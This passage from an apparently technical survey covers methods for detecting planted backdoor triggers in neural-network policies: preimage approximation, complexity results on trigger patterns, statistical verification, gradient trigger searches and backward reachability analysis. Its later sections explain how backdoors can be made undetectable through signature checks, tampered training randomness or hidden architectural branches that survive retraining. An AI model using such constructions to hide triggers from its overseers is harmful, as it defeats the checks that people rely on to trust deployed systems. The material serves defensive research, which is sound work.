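In the toy policy, the first upper bound over the whole square proves that every dangerous input satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. For these inputs, the number entering the unit is at least −0.98, where the old limit was −1.98. The new limit gives a steeper upper line, and the same calculation now proves that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Further rounds give 1.75 and 1.875, each halving the distance to 2. After seven rounds, the lower bound on x₁ + x₂ is about 1.984, so the unit must be active for every dangerous input. The eighth round gives the exact triangle,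 x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99, without splitting the square.

INVPROP chooses a direction c and computes a lower bound on cᵀx over all inputs whose output is in the dangerous-action set. This bound defines a half-space that contains every dangerous input. Intersecting the half-spaces for several directions gives an over-approximation of the set of dangerous inputs. To compute each bound, the algorithm attaches a multiplier γ ≥ 0 to the dangerous-output condition and adjusts it by gradient ascent. With γ = 0, the output condition drops out and the method reduces to ordinary linear relaxation.

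The choice of directions affects how closely the bounds fit the set. On the toy policy, the direction (1, 1) gives the triangle itself, but the two horizontal and two vertical directions give a square box with sides of 0.01, which has twice the triangle's area. Kotha and colleagues expect such boxes to be the most practical when there are many inputs.

In a deeper network, a tighter limit on one unit can tighten the limits in earlier and later layers, so INVPROP goes over the layers repeatedly. On a simple control problem traced ten steps backward, its over-approximation was 1.46 times the size of the true set. An earlier method took more than twice as long and gave an over-approximation about 4,000 times the size of the true set.

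If the dangerous-output condition leads to a contradiction, the region contains no dangerous input. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to a leading verifier and tested it on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. The task was to prove that perturbing a given image cannot cause a certain error. Without INVPROP, the verifier proved 48 of the 116 cases that it could not settle almost immediately, taking at most five minutes on each. With INVPROP, it proved six more. They applied the output condition only to the last two intermediate layers, because the computation needed to tighten the bounds on every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

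An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, which is a problem if a network has several triggers. If the toy policy had a second trigger near (0, 0), any convex set containing both corners would also contain the diagonal between them, most of which is harmless. Cutting the input domain into pieces first solves this. In one of Kotha and colleagues' experiments, the true set was not convex, and a single over-approximation was 4.39 times its size. Cutting the domain into four reduced the ratio to 1.14 and increased the time from about 4 to 12 seconds.

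Zhang and colleagues found INVPROP slightly faster and tighter than PREMAP when over-approximating the parking network's preimages. On the larger controllers, PREMAP's choice of cuts mattered more. For Dubinsrejoin, INVPROP's over-approximation was still 1.88 times the estimated size of the preimage after 361 seconds, while PREMAP's was 1.23 times that size in under nine seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's cuts with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

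### Separating dangerous inputs from sampled harmless ones

In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) also work backward through the layers, but they use a logical solver to find a simple shape around the dangerous set. They do this with an interpolant, a formula that is true of everything in one set and false of everything in another.

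The algorithm first runs the network on a sample of inputs and keeps the harmless ones. Then, starting at the last layer, the solver finds an interpolant that contains every value the layer would send into the dangerous-action set and none of the values that the harmless samples produce at the same point in the network. This interpolant becomes the target for the layer before, and the process repeats layer by layer back to the input. The final interpolant contains every dangerous input and excludes every harmless sample. To get an under-approximation, the algorithm instead encloses the harmless inputs, keeps the enclosure away from sampled dangerous ones, and takes everything outside it.

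In Dathathri and colleagues' example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units classifies points by quadrant. The over-approximation of the set of inputs classified as third-quadrant needed five polytopes, using 150 samples from outside that quadrant. The under-approximation needed two, using 50 samples from inside it. Both showed that the network misclassifies parts of the third and fourth quadrants, even though it was 99.65% accurate on test data. A search for accidental triggers would look for small, unplanted failures like these.

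The method works on one layer at a time because checking an interpolant across the whole network would take too much computation. The single-layer checks still take up most of the running time, and Zhang and colleagues note that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. The polytopes are simple enough for a person to read, which would help an analyst work out what a trigger consists of.

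### The successor to PREMAP

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* presents PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP that also handles convolutional networks. The largest gain comes from choosing better neurons to split. PREMAP2 favours neurons whose relaxation error loosens the final bound most, rather than those that divide the samples evenly, as PREMAP does. It also uses each split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers and on the inputs, and draws new samples when a region has too few left.

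PREMAP and PREMAP2 were tested on images of traffic signs, with ten minutes to under-approximate the set of harmless contents for a patch measuring between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels. In the cases that needed cuts, PREMAP reached the target of 90% coverage 32% of the time on a fully connected network and 30% on a convolutional one, while PREMAP2 reached it 79% and 68% of the time. Even a run that reaches the target can leave a tenth of the harmless patches uncertified, and it does not separate them from any harmful ones.

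The comparison on controllers is less clear, because both tools used only neuron cuts. On Cartpole, PREMAP reached 27% coverage in ten minutes and PREMAP2 reached 78% in 21 seconds. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP achieved no coverage and PREMAP2 reached 47%. But with input cuts, PREMAP had already reached 75% on Dubinsrejoin in about three minutes, for what appears to be the same input region. For a policy with few inputs, the older tool may still be the better choice.

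### When no sample lands on the trigger

Both tools rely on random samples to decide when to stop. This works well for ordinary actions, but it can fail badly for a rare trigger.

To set a target volume, PREMAP draws random points from the input domain, estimates the volume of the preimage from the fraction that land in it, and multiplies the estimate by the desired coverage, for example 0.9. When computing an under-approximation, the loop continues only while the estimated volume of the polytopes is below the target. If no point lands in the preimage, the target is zero, which an empty under-approximation already meets, so the loop stops before the first cut.

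With its default settings, PREMAP2 starts with 10,000 samples. The toy policy's triangle covers 0.00005 of the square, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 0.61.

PREMAP2 stops when the ratio of the approximation's estimated volume to the preimage's reaches a threshold. If every sample misses the triangle, both estimates are zero and the ratio is undefined. The published pseudocode doesn't handle this case. PREMAP2 draws extra samples only after the loop has started and chosen a region to cut.

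A sample that happened to land in the triangle would not be enough to fix the first bound either, because both tools choose α to maximize the smooth score summed over all the samples. On the toy policy, x₁ + x₂ − 1.98 is negative for nearly every sample, so increasing α lowers their scores. The total is highest at α = 0, which gives an empty under-approximation, even though α = 1 would give the exact answer. The loop can still recover by cutting if a sample has landed in the triangle, and one neuron cut is enough here. Otherwise, the estimated gap between the preimage and the polytope is zero everywhere, so no region appears to need cutting.

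PREMAP2 can report confidence intervals for its volumes, but they don't reveal the problem. It computes them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the original sample and measuring how much the estimate varies. If the original sample contains no dangerous input, neither do the resamples, so the interval for the preimage's volume runs from zero to zero. A standard binomial calculation better reflects the uncertainty. After 10,000 misses, it gives a 95% upper limit on the volume of about 0.0003, which is six times the true area of the triangle.

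Users can also have PREMAP2 weight some inputs more heavily, such as those that represent dangerous conditions. But the tool applies the weights to points it has drawn uniformly, so they cannot help in a region that contains none of those points.

PREMAP's guarantees on the polytopes themselves do not depend on sampling. It uses samples to choose regions, cuts and slopes, but the linear bounds are valid for any slope between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0. The coverage figures have no such guarantee, because they are calculated by dividing by an estimated volume. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their method is sound for statements such as "the network is safe on at least 90% of this region", but the proof assumes the exact volume of the polytopes, while the pseudocode uses an estimate. The exact volume can be calculated by adding the volumes of the individual polytopes, because they don't overlap.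 Even with a proof of safety on 90% of a region, the remaining 10% could contain a trigger 2,000 times larger than the toy policy's.

PREMAP2's shortcuts need more care. When it computes an under-approximation, it can discard a region that contains no dangerous samples. This may discard a trigger, but the remaining polytopes are still valid. When all the samples fall on one side of a possible neuron cut, PREMAP2 treats the neuron as stable and keeps that side. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* acknowledges that the other side may exist but be very small.

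Dropping the side with no samples would break the guarantee of an over-approximation. The toy policy's unit is active on only 0.02% of the square, so 10,000 samples all fall on the inactive side about 14% of the time. If the tool kept only that side, it would return an empty over-approximation, which would look like proof that the policy has no trigger. The pseudocode covers only under-approximations, so before relying on an empty result, users should check how the program handles over-approximations or turn the shortcut off.

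Without such a shortcut, over-approximation is the safer way to look for rare triggers. If no sample lands in the preimage, the target volume is again zero, but PREMAP now continues until the over-approximation's estimated volume falls to zero or the loop reaches its round limit. On the toy policy, the over-approximation would shrink toward the corner and still contain the whole triangle whenever PREMAP stopped. Symbolic interpolation has the same advantage, since its over-approximation needs only harmless samples, which are easy to find.

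An analyst who needs an under-approximation can set the target volume by hand or let the loop run until it has split every unstable neuron. The analyst can also use a solver such as Marabou to find one dangerous input, then run PREMAP on a small box around it, where dangerous inputs take up a much larger share of the volume.

Drawing more samples helps only with small input domains. We would need about 60,000 points for a 95% chance of hitting the toy policy's triangle, which is feasible. But suppose a trigger is a 3 × 3 patch that works only when each of its nine pixels is within a particular tenth of its range. The working patches are one billionth of all possible patches, so a 95% chance of hitting one would take about three billion samples.

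## Telling a trigger from other dangerous inputs

A preimage contains every input that makes the policy take the forbidden action, but some may be unrelated to a trigger. A planted trigger is usually a pattern, such as a patch of pixels, that works on many observations. An isolated dangerous input may become harmless if any part of the observation changes.

### A single input and a pattern

With the network f, the input domain C and the dangerous-action set O as before, a dangerous input exists if

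there is an x in C such that f(x) is in O.

A pattern has to work on more than one input. Let I be the patch, meaning the positions in the input that an attacker can overwrite, and let A be the set of ordinary inputs. Write x[I ↦ τ] for the input x after the attacker has written the values τ over the patch. A trigger pattern exists if

there is a τ such that, for all x in A, f(x[I ↦ τ]) is in O.

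The toy policy takes the dangerous action when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99, so it has dangerous inputs, but it has no trigger pattern for an attacker who controls only the sensor x₁. Even at x₁ = 1, the policy takes the action only if x₂ is at least 0.99, the top 1% of its range, so no value of x₁ works for every x₂. If the policy instead took the dangerous action whenever x₁ ≥ 0.995, regardless of x₂, every value of x₁ from 0.995 to 1 would be a trigger.

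Each choice of τ defines a slice of the input domain, and τ is a trigger if the whole slice lies inside the preimage, so an analyst can search the preimage for complete slices. If an under-approximation of the preimage contains a whole slice, that slice's τ is a trigger, and if an over-approximation contains no whole slice, the patch has no trigger. Real triggers sometimes fail, so measuring what fraction of a slice the preimage covers can be more useful than requiring all of it.

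*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) describes a check that takes less computation and only requires running the network. It copies part of a suspicious image, pastes it into the same place in several clean images, and compares the outputs. If the copied part contains a trigger, the network should give all the edited images the attacker's label. An analyst could do the same with a dangerous observation that a solver returned as a witness, but would have to guess which part to copy.

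### Why patterns are harder to find

In the September 2026 preprint *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm proves that the pattern question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each value in the patch comes from a finite list. The question is whether a trigger exists, given a ReLU network, a patch, the list of allowed values, a set of ordinary inputs defined by linear inequalities, and a target class.

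Robustness certification asks whether every input in a region gets an acceptable output. If the answer is no, a single failing input proves it, and anyone can check that input by running the network. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind form the class co-NP. A claimed trigger is harder to verify, because we have to confirm that it works on every ordinary input, which is itself a robustness question.

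Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some easily checked condition holds?" "Complete" means the trigger problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

To prove this, Wurm starts from a logic problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given a formula over two groups of true-or-false variables, u and v, the problem is to decide whether some setting of u makes the formula true for every setting of v. The negation of this formula is a list of m clauses joined by "and", so the original formula is true exactly when at least one clause fails. Wurm builds a ReLU network that counts the satisfied clauses, much as Marzari and colleagues did in their proof about counting dangerous inputs. A second output is fixed at m − ½, and the network predicts the target class when the count is below it. The u inputs form the patch,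 with 0 and 1 as the allowed values, and the v inputs are the rest of the image. A patch is then a trigger exactly when every setting of v makes at least one clause fail.

Suppose the two clauses are "u or v" and "u or not v". If u = 0, one of them fails whatever v is, so the count never exceeds 1. This is below the threshold of 1.5, so u = 0 is a trigger. If u = 1, both clauses hold, the count is 2, and the network chooses the other class. Wurm also shows that values of v other than 0 and 1 cannot produce a higher count than the best true-or-false setting, so the correspondence still holds when v can take those values.

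This result limits what we can build out of existing verifiers. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes in which each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Robustness certification is on the first level and the trigger problem is on the second. If a method could always settle the trigger problem with polynomially many robustness queries, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that such queries could also solve every problem on its higher levels. Most complexity theorists don't expect this.

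A complete method, meaning one that always reaches the right answer, can still use exponentially many queries. It could try every allowed patch and run a robustness verifier on each. This takes 256 queries for one grey pixel with 256 levels, and 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, for a 3 × 3 patch. The theorem is also about the worst case. Its proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles, and a trained policy with a planted trigger may be much easier to search.

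### False triggers between the allowed values

Gradient-based searches usually let the values in a patch vary continuously, as do most preimage methods. Wurm gives an example where this produces a false trigger. The network has one input, u, and a single clause, "u or not u or u", which is always true. At u = 0 and u = 1 the count is 1, above the threshold of ½, so neither allowed value is a trigger.

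The network represents "u" and "not u" by two ramps that both reach zero at u = ½. At that point both evaluate to false, the count falls to zero, and the network outputs the target class. Any value between 0.25 and 0.625 has the same effect. A continuous search would therefore easily find a "trigger" in a network that has none.

Wurm suggests that this could explain why gradient-based methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but he does not test the explanation. It seems more plausible for coarse inputs than for fine ones. An image with 256 brightness levels has only small gaps between neighbouring values, but LavaWorld uses integer codes, and the agent could never see an observation with a number halfway between two of them. A preimage computed over a box of real numbers would include such observations, so an analyst should check that a suspicious region contains at least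 one allowed value. If a sensor can report ½, a trigger at that value is genuine.

We don't know whether the real-valued version of the problem is as hard as the finite one. Wurm shows that it is also in Σ₂ᵖ, so it is no harder in this sense. His hardness proof does not carry over, because an attacker who can choose ½ no longer has to commit to true or false. If the real-valued version is easier, continuous searches solve an easier problem than the one defenders usually face.

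### Checking many images at once

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) gives up completeness and aims for a statistical guarantee. Its method draws K images at random and tries to prove that no single patch makes the network give all of them the target label. For each image, it keeps the pixels outside the patch fixed and lets those inside take any value. It bounds the network's outputs by abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with simpler sets that contain them. The version it uses, DeepPoly, is a form of linear relaxation.

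For each image, the method derives linear constraints that a patch must satisfy to produce the target label. These constraints over-approximate the preimage, which is the set of patches that work on that image. A trigger has to work on all K images, so the method combines their constraints. If the combined constraints have no solution at any patch position, no patch can produce the target label on all K images.

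A backdoor rarely works every time, so Pham and Sun choose a success rate θ and ask whether any trigger reaches it. A patch that works on a share θ of all images works on all K randomly drawn images with probability θᴷ, which is 0.59 for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. If such a patch existed, the method could rule out a shared trigger for at most 41% of the five-image sets it draws. It draws sets until a sequential statistical test provides enough evidence that the true share is above 41%, or stops without a conclusion. On one small network, this took 95 rounds for label 0 and 188 for label 2.

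A "safe" result means that, within the test's error rates, no patch of the given size reaches the success rate θ on the chosen population of images. A trigger that works less often could still exist. The guarantee also assumes that the trigger is in the same position in every image. Pham and Sun explain how to adapt the method to a backdoor that works on only one class of images, by drawing images from that class alone. Triggers that change with the image, such as a realistic reflection, are much harder to include.

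They first tested the part of the method that checks a fixed set of images, using 51 image classifiers trained on clean data, mostly for handwritten digits. Each classifier had ten target labels, which made 510 tasks, and the method found 455 of them safe. But for each of these, it proved only that no 3 × 3 patch worked on every image selected from the first 100 in the test set. It would have missed a patch that worked on all but one of those images.

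The statistical guarantee took more computation. Pham and Sun tried it on six small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the method cleared all ten labels on three of them and nine on a fourth. On a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, the method averaged almost six hours per label.

On another of the six, the method found two working triggers at a success rate of 80%, although the training data contained no backdoor. Neither the pattern test nor a preimage can distinguish such accidental triggers from planted ones.

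Pham and Sun then trained 45 networks on poisoned data, with a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of 20% of the images. The attack worked on 33 networks, and the method recovered the exact white square from all 33. But the test was easier than a defender's task, because Pham and Sun used the known trigger to select images on which the attack worked. The method also falls back on numerical optimisation when the solver's first candidate fails, so the result is not evidence that set computation alone can recover a trigger.

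### Searching with gradients

Gradient-based searches came earlier. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, presented a method that treats each label in turn as the attacker's possible target and looks for the smallest patch that sends nearly all images to it. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where Δ holds the colours of the patch and m, the mask, is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At m = 0 the pixel keeps its original colour, and at m = 1 the patch replaces it completely. The method adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise the classification error towards the target label, plus a penalty λ times the sum of the mask. It adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

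A planted trigger creates a shortcut to its target label, so the patch for that label should be unusually small. The method flags any label whose patch is far smaller than the median across all labels.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. It identified all six as backdoored and none of the clean ones, but it wrongly flagged 23 uninfected labels in a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 labels.

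The patches it found sometimes differed from the ones the attackers had planted. In four networks, they appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar to the originals. In the other two, which were backdoored by an attack that designs the trigger to excite particular neurons, the patches were much smaller and appeared elsewhere in the image. In one case, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed mask added up to only 311. The small patch still worked and activated the same neurons. A defender can therefore find a way to set off a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger.

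A preimage would contain both patches, while the gradient search returns one patch per label. Later methods are meant to recover more of the set. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes two that use generative models, GangSweep and MESA, the second of which is meant to recover the whole distribution of triggers. None of these searches can prove that a trigger is absent.

*Neural Cleanse* may also be a poor fit for policies. Its outlier test needs many uninfected labels for comparison, but a policy may have only four or five actions. Some of those actions may be easy to induce for ordinary reasons.

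### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some attackers can hide a backdoor from any efficient search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The simpler one uses a digital signature scheme. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The attacker adds a check to the network that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the output the attacker wants. The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

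Even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find any input on which this network differs from the original. They might notice the signature check, which this construction does not hide, but they still could not produce a trigger. Each message also needs its own signature, so no single τ works on every input, and a complete search for a trigger pattern would correctly find none.

The other construction hides the backdoor itself from someone who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give versions for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, random cosine feature networks and random ReLU networks. In the cosine version, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The ReLU version relies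 on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of the variables in noisy data.

In the cosine version, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, instead of overwriting a patch. Anyone who sees a single triggered input can reuse the vector. Both versions are proofs of concept, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training by gradient descent.

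The proofs don't rule out a complete method, because they apply to algorithms that run in polynomial time, and an exact preimage computation can take exponential time. On the network with the signature check, this computation would eventually list valid pairs of messages and signatures, which amounts to forging signatures by brute force.

A policy that picks one of a few actions is a classifier of observations, so the signature construction should carry over to it. Suppose the original policy never takes the forbidden action. A non-empty under-approximation would then contain a valid signature, which the analyst cannot feasibly forge. An empty over-approximation would be wrong, because triggers exist. A fast method whose sets are always valid must therefore return an empty under-approximation and a non-empty over-approximation, and the analyst learns nothing from either.

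*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoored models whose weights have almost the same probability distribution as those of honestly trained ones, if the training meets certain conditions. No test of the weights can then reliably show whether someone planted a backdoor, even with unlimited computing time. A complete preimage would still contain the dangerous inputs, but it would not show whether the model's trainer had kept a key for finding them.

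Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a model can learn to recognise triggers from those labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover a rule that recognises them about as well. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot enter the model this way. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

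The argument assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem. A backward search might supply some of these inputs, but nobody appears to have combined the two.

An attacker can also build the trigger into the structure of the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a hidden branch to the network's graph of operations. In one experiment it cites, such a backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights succeeded less than 2% of the time. Backward propagation would pass through the hidden branch like any other part of the network. But some attacks insert the branch when software converts the network into a form that a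 particular machine can run, so the analyst has to examine the converted version.

### When the same action can be right or wrong

Braking hard is right when a child runs into the road and dangerous on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. The preimage of "brake hard" contains both situations. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a standard from outside the policy, such as a rule, a reference policy or a person's judgement.

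Suppose a policy reads the distance to the car ahead. It brakes hard below 10 metres, as it should, but also between 60 and 61 metres, where there is no reason to. If a backward search looks only for violations of a rule against hard braking when the car ahead is more than 30 metres away, it returns only the interval from 60 to 61. The rule is easy to add to the search because it only restricts the input domain. But someone has to write it, and real driving would need many more rules.

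Suppose instead that the analyst has a trusted reference policy that brakes hard below 8 metres. The analyst can combine the two networks into one larger network and search for inputs on which the suspect policy brakes hard and the reference does not. The search finds two intervals, from 8 to 10 metres and from 60 to 61 metres. The first may be a harmless difference in driving style, yet it is twice as wide as the second, which is the trigger. The size of a region is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a trigger.

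A defender seldom has such a reference policy. A substitute trained on the same data may have the same flaw, and comparing the two policies would then not reveal it.

Yu and colleagues compare the policy with its own usual behaviour. They report that backdoors detectably shift the distribution of actions even on inputs without the trigger, so their method does not have to reconstruct the trigger. They do not address attackers who deliberately keep this shift small, which they leave to future work. The method can raise an alarm while the policy is running, but it does not identify which inputs would set off the backdoor.

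People can also judge the regions directly if the inputs have a clear meaning, such as distance or speed. This becomes impractical when there are hundreds of polytopes, as there were in PREMAP's under-approximation for the Dubinsrejoin controller. A reviewer would then have to look at only a few examples from each region and could miss the ones that matter.

Sometimes no single action is wrong but the actions together are, as with the cost limit that Guo and colleagues use. For example, one sharp stop may be acceptable when ten are not. An analyst can add a running total of the cost to the state and treat any state whose total is above the limit as unsafe. This catches individual episodes that exceed the limit, but a policy can have a few such episodes and still keep its expected total within the limit.

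*Plan2Cleanse* counts any sequence of moves that leads to a low return as a valid trigger, instead of writing a detailed rule. It therefore can't distinguish a backdoor from a situation in which every competent policy would do badly.

A misaligned aim may not correspond to any set of outputs. The agent that ignored coins moved through its levels competently, and each of its moves would have been right in some situation, so no list of forbidden moves can distinguish it from an agent with the intended goal. An analyst could instead describe the bad outcome as a state, such as reaching the end of a level without the coin, and work backward from there, but this requires knowing what the wrong aim leads to.

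If the analyst doesn't know, they have to use a substitute, such as a list of actions the policy must never take. Even if the over-approximation for those actions is empty, the policy might still have the wrong aim and pursue it entirely through permitted actions.

### Planted triggers in policies

A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that recovered a planted trigger in a policy by backward propagation, although one could exist under a different name. The closest work on policies is *Plan2Cleanse*, which finds triggers through rollouts. The closest work with sets is Pham and Sun's experiment on digit classifiers, whose decisions don't affect their next inputs.

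We therefore don't know how often backward propagation would find a planted trigger in a policy, or how many other dangerous regions an analyst would have to sort through to recognise it. As a small first experiment, researchers could plant a trigger in a policy with four or five inputs, where exact inversion is still feasible, and compare the planted slice with the rest of the preimage.

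## Going back through several time steps

A preimage shows which observations make a policy take a forbidden action, but not whether the policy will ever receive one. Each observation depends on the policy's earlier actions. To find out how the system could reach a dangerous input, or an unsafe state such as a collision, an analyst has to work backward in time through both the network and the environment's dynamics.

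The toy policy shows how much the dynamics matter. It takes the dangerous action when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99, which is a small triangle in the corner of the unit square. Suppose the policy sees the full state, and the dangerous action ends the run. Everywhere else the policy takes a safe action, which moves each coordinate halfway to 1. Let d be the total distance that remains,

d = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂).

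The triangle consists of the states with d ≤ 0.01. Each safe action halves d, so states with d up to 0.02 enter the triangle within one step, and states with d up to 0.04 within two. The states that lead into the triangle form a larger triangle, whose legs double with each step back. After six steps back, the legs measure 0.64 and the larger triangle covers 0.64²/2, or 20.5%, of the square. After eight, it covers the whole square, so every run ends in the dangerous action and a tester would find it on the first rollout.

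Suppose instead that the safe action halves each coordinate. After any safe action both coordinates are at most 0.5, so their sum is at most 1, and no state outside the triangle leads into it. The policy and its violation rate of 0.005% are unchanged, but the dangerous action now happens only if a run starts inside the triangle or someone tampers with the sensors. Tampering is a real concern with planted triggers, and a search through the dynamics does not cover it because the dynamics don't produce false sensor readings.

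### What some action could do and what the policy does

Let p(s, u) be the state that follows s when the agent takes action u. Let U be the set of allowed actions, X the region in which the system operates, and T the target, which may be a set of unsafe states or a set of trigger states. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, distinguish two sets of states that lead to T in one step. The backreachable set contains the states from which some allowed action leads there:

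R(T) = { s in X : p(s, u) is in T for some u in U }.

The backprojection set contains the states from which this particular policy π leads there:

P(T) = { s : p(s, π(s)) is in T }.

Suppose the toy environment allows both safe moves, halfway to 1 and halving. The backreachable set of the trigger is then the triangle with d ≤ 0.02, whichever move the policy prefers. For a policy that always halves, the backprojection set is empty. (Many papers call the backprojection set a "backward reachable set", so readers need to check whether the policy is part of the definition.)

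The backreachable set does not depend on the network. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) recommends it for controllers that are black boxes or do not exist yet. The set could also help a defender who cannot inspect the weights. If no starting state can reach the target under any sequence of allowed actions, no policy can take the system there, backdoored or not. But a car that can steer can usually also be steered into a crash, and in most systems the backreachable set is likewise too large to rule out reaching the target.

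Rober and colleagues compute the backreachable set first for another reason. Linear relaxation only works over a bounded region of inputs, and its bounds are looser when the region is larger. A target such as an obstacle doesn't determine which earlier states to consider, so they use the backreachable set as the region. It contains the whole backprojection set, so restricting the search to it misses none of the states in the backprojection set.

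A made-up example of a cart on a track illustrates the gain. The cart's position x is between −10 and 2, and at each step it moves by u, which is between −1 and 1. An obstacle occupies the positions from 0 to 1. The policy is u = ReLU(x)/2, so a cart at a negative position stays put and a cart at a positive position moves to 1.5x. The exact backprojection set therefore runs from 0 to 0.67, while the backreachable set runs from −1 to 2.

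If we relax the policy over the whole track, the upper bound is u ≤ (x + 10)/12, and a cart constrained only by this bound could hit the obstacle from as far back as −0.77. If we relax it over only the backreachable set, the upper bound is u ≤ (x + 1)/3, and the farthest such position is −0.25. If we also split the backreachable set at 0, the policy is linear on each side and the answer is exact.

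### HyBReach-LP step by step

HyBReach-LP, Rober and colleagues' algorithm for linear dynamics, automates this procedure. It requires the next state to be As + Bu + c, where the matrices A and B and the vector c are known. It starts from the target and does the following for each time step backward.

1. It bounds the backreachable set with a box. For each number in the state, it solves one linear program for the smallest value and one for the largest, over all allowed states and actions that lead into the set from the previous round.
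2. It cuts this box into at most r parts.
3. On each part, it computes linear lower and upper bounds on the policy's output.
4. On each part, it again solves two linear programs for each number in the state. This time the action has to lie between the bounds on the policy, and the path has to continue all the way to the target. The results form a small box.
5. It encloses all the small boxes in one larger box, which is the over-approximation of the backprojection set for this time step. It then relaxes the policy once more over the larger box, for use in later rounds.

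If the state has n numbers and the algorithm goes back τ time steps, the fourth step requires

2 · n · r · τ

linear programs. With six state numbers, 750 parts and six time steps, this is 54,000. The algorithm can skip some of them, because a part that already lies inside the box found so far cannot enlarge it.

The choice of cuts greatly affects the result. HyBReach-LP draws random states from the backreachable box, simulates them, and puts a rectangle around those that reach the target. The final answer must contain these states, so tighter bounds near them would help little. The algorithm therefore cuts the part furthest from the rectangle, and stops cutting a part once it is very small or the linear constraints show that nothing in it reaches the target.

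If the trigger is rare, the sample may contain no such states, leaving no rectangle to guide the cuts. An analyst could then use equal parts instead without losing the guarantee.

### One step at a time or several at once

There are two ways to go back more than one step. A concrete method puts a box around the set at each step and uses that box as the next target. A symbolic method combines the constraints for all the steps and puts a box only around the final result.

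The boxes introduce error in the concrete method. Suppose the target is a square and the dynamics rotate every state by 45 degrees around the square's centre. One step back, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If we use each box as the next target, the area doubles at every step, so after six steps the box has 64 times the area of the true set. A symbolic method makes no error here, because the six rotations add up to 270 degrees, which leaves the square upright.

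HyBReach-LP is symbolic, meaning it includes every step up to the target, because linear programs are fast enough to allow this. Some error remains because the constraints only require a path to pass through the box around each intermediate set, and a path can pass through a corner of the box that lies outside the true set. On a problem with two state variables, Rober and colleagues found error even when they cut the box into 10,000 equal parts.

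The problem was a double integrator, a point on a line whose state is its position and velocity and whose control is its acceleration. The policy had two hidden layers of five units. At the last step, HyBReach-LP's box had 5.7 times the area of the smallest rectangle around the true set and took 0.84 seconds to compute. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) presents two earlier algorithms. The simpler one gave a box with 25.5 times the rectangle's area in about the same time. The other, which refines its boxes afterwards, took 1.4 seconds and gave a box with 4 times the area. The guided cuts reached the lowest achievable error in two seconds, while equal cuts had not reached it after five.

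### Nonlinear dynamics

A robot that moves at speed v in direction θ changes its position by v·cos θ and v·sin θ, which no matrix can express. For such systems Rober and colleagues use BReach-MILP, which solves mixed-integer linear programs. These allow some variables to take only the values 0 and 1, and such a variable can record whether a ReLU unit is on. Let z be the number entering the unit, with limits l and u, let y be the output, and let δ be 0 or 1. The constraints are

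y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force y to equal z if δ is 1 and to be zero if δ is 0. The network therefore contributes no error, which helps when looking for a trigger that a loose relaxation might hide. However, a solver may have to try very many combinations of zeros and ones.

The method still has to approximate the dynamics, so it breaks them down into functions of one variable, such as cos θ, and encloses each between two functions made of straight pieces. It does this first over the whole operating region, to find the backreachable box, and then again more tightly over that box. It then minimises and maximises each number in the state, as before. The basic version is concrete, so the errors from the boxes build up. Rober and colleagues also tried a compromise, with one symbolic computation after every three concrete steps, which gave tighter sets.

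### From ground robots to a quadrotor

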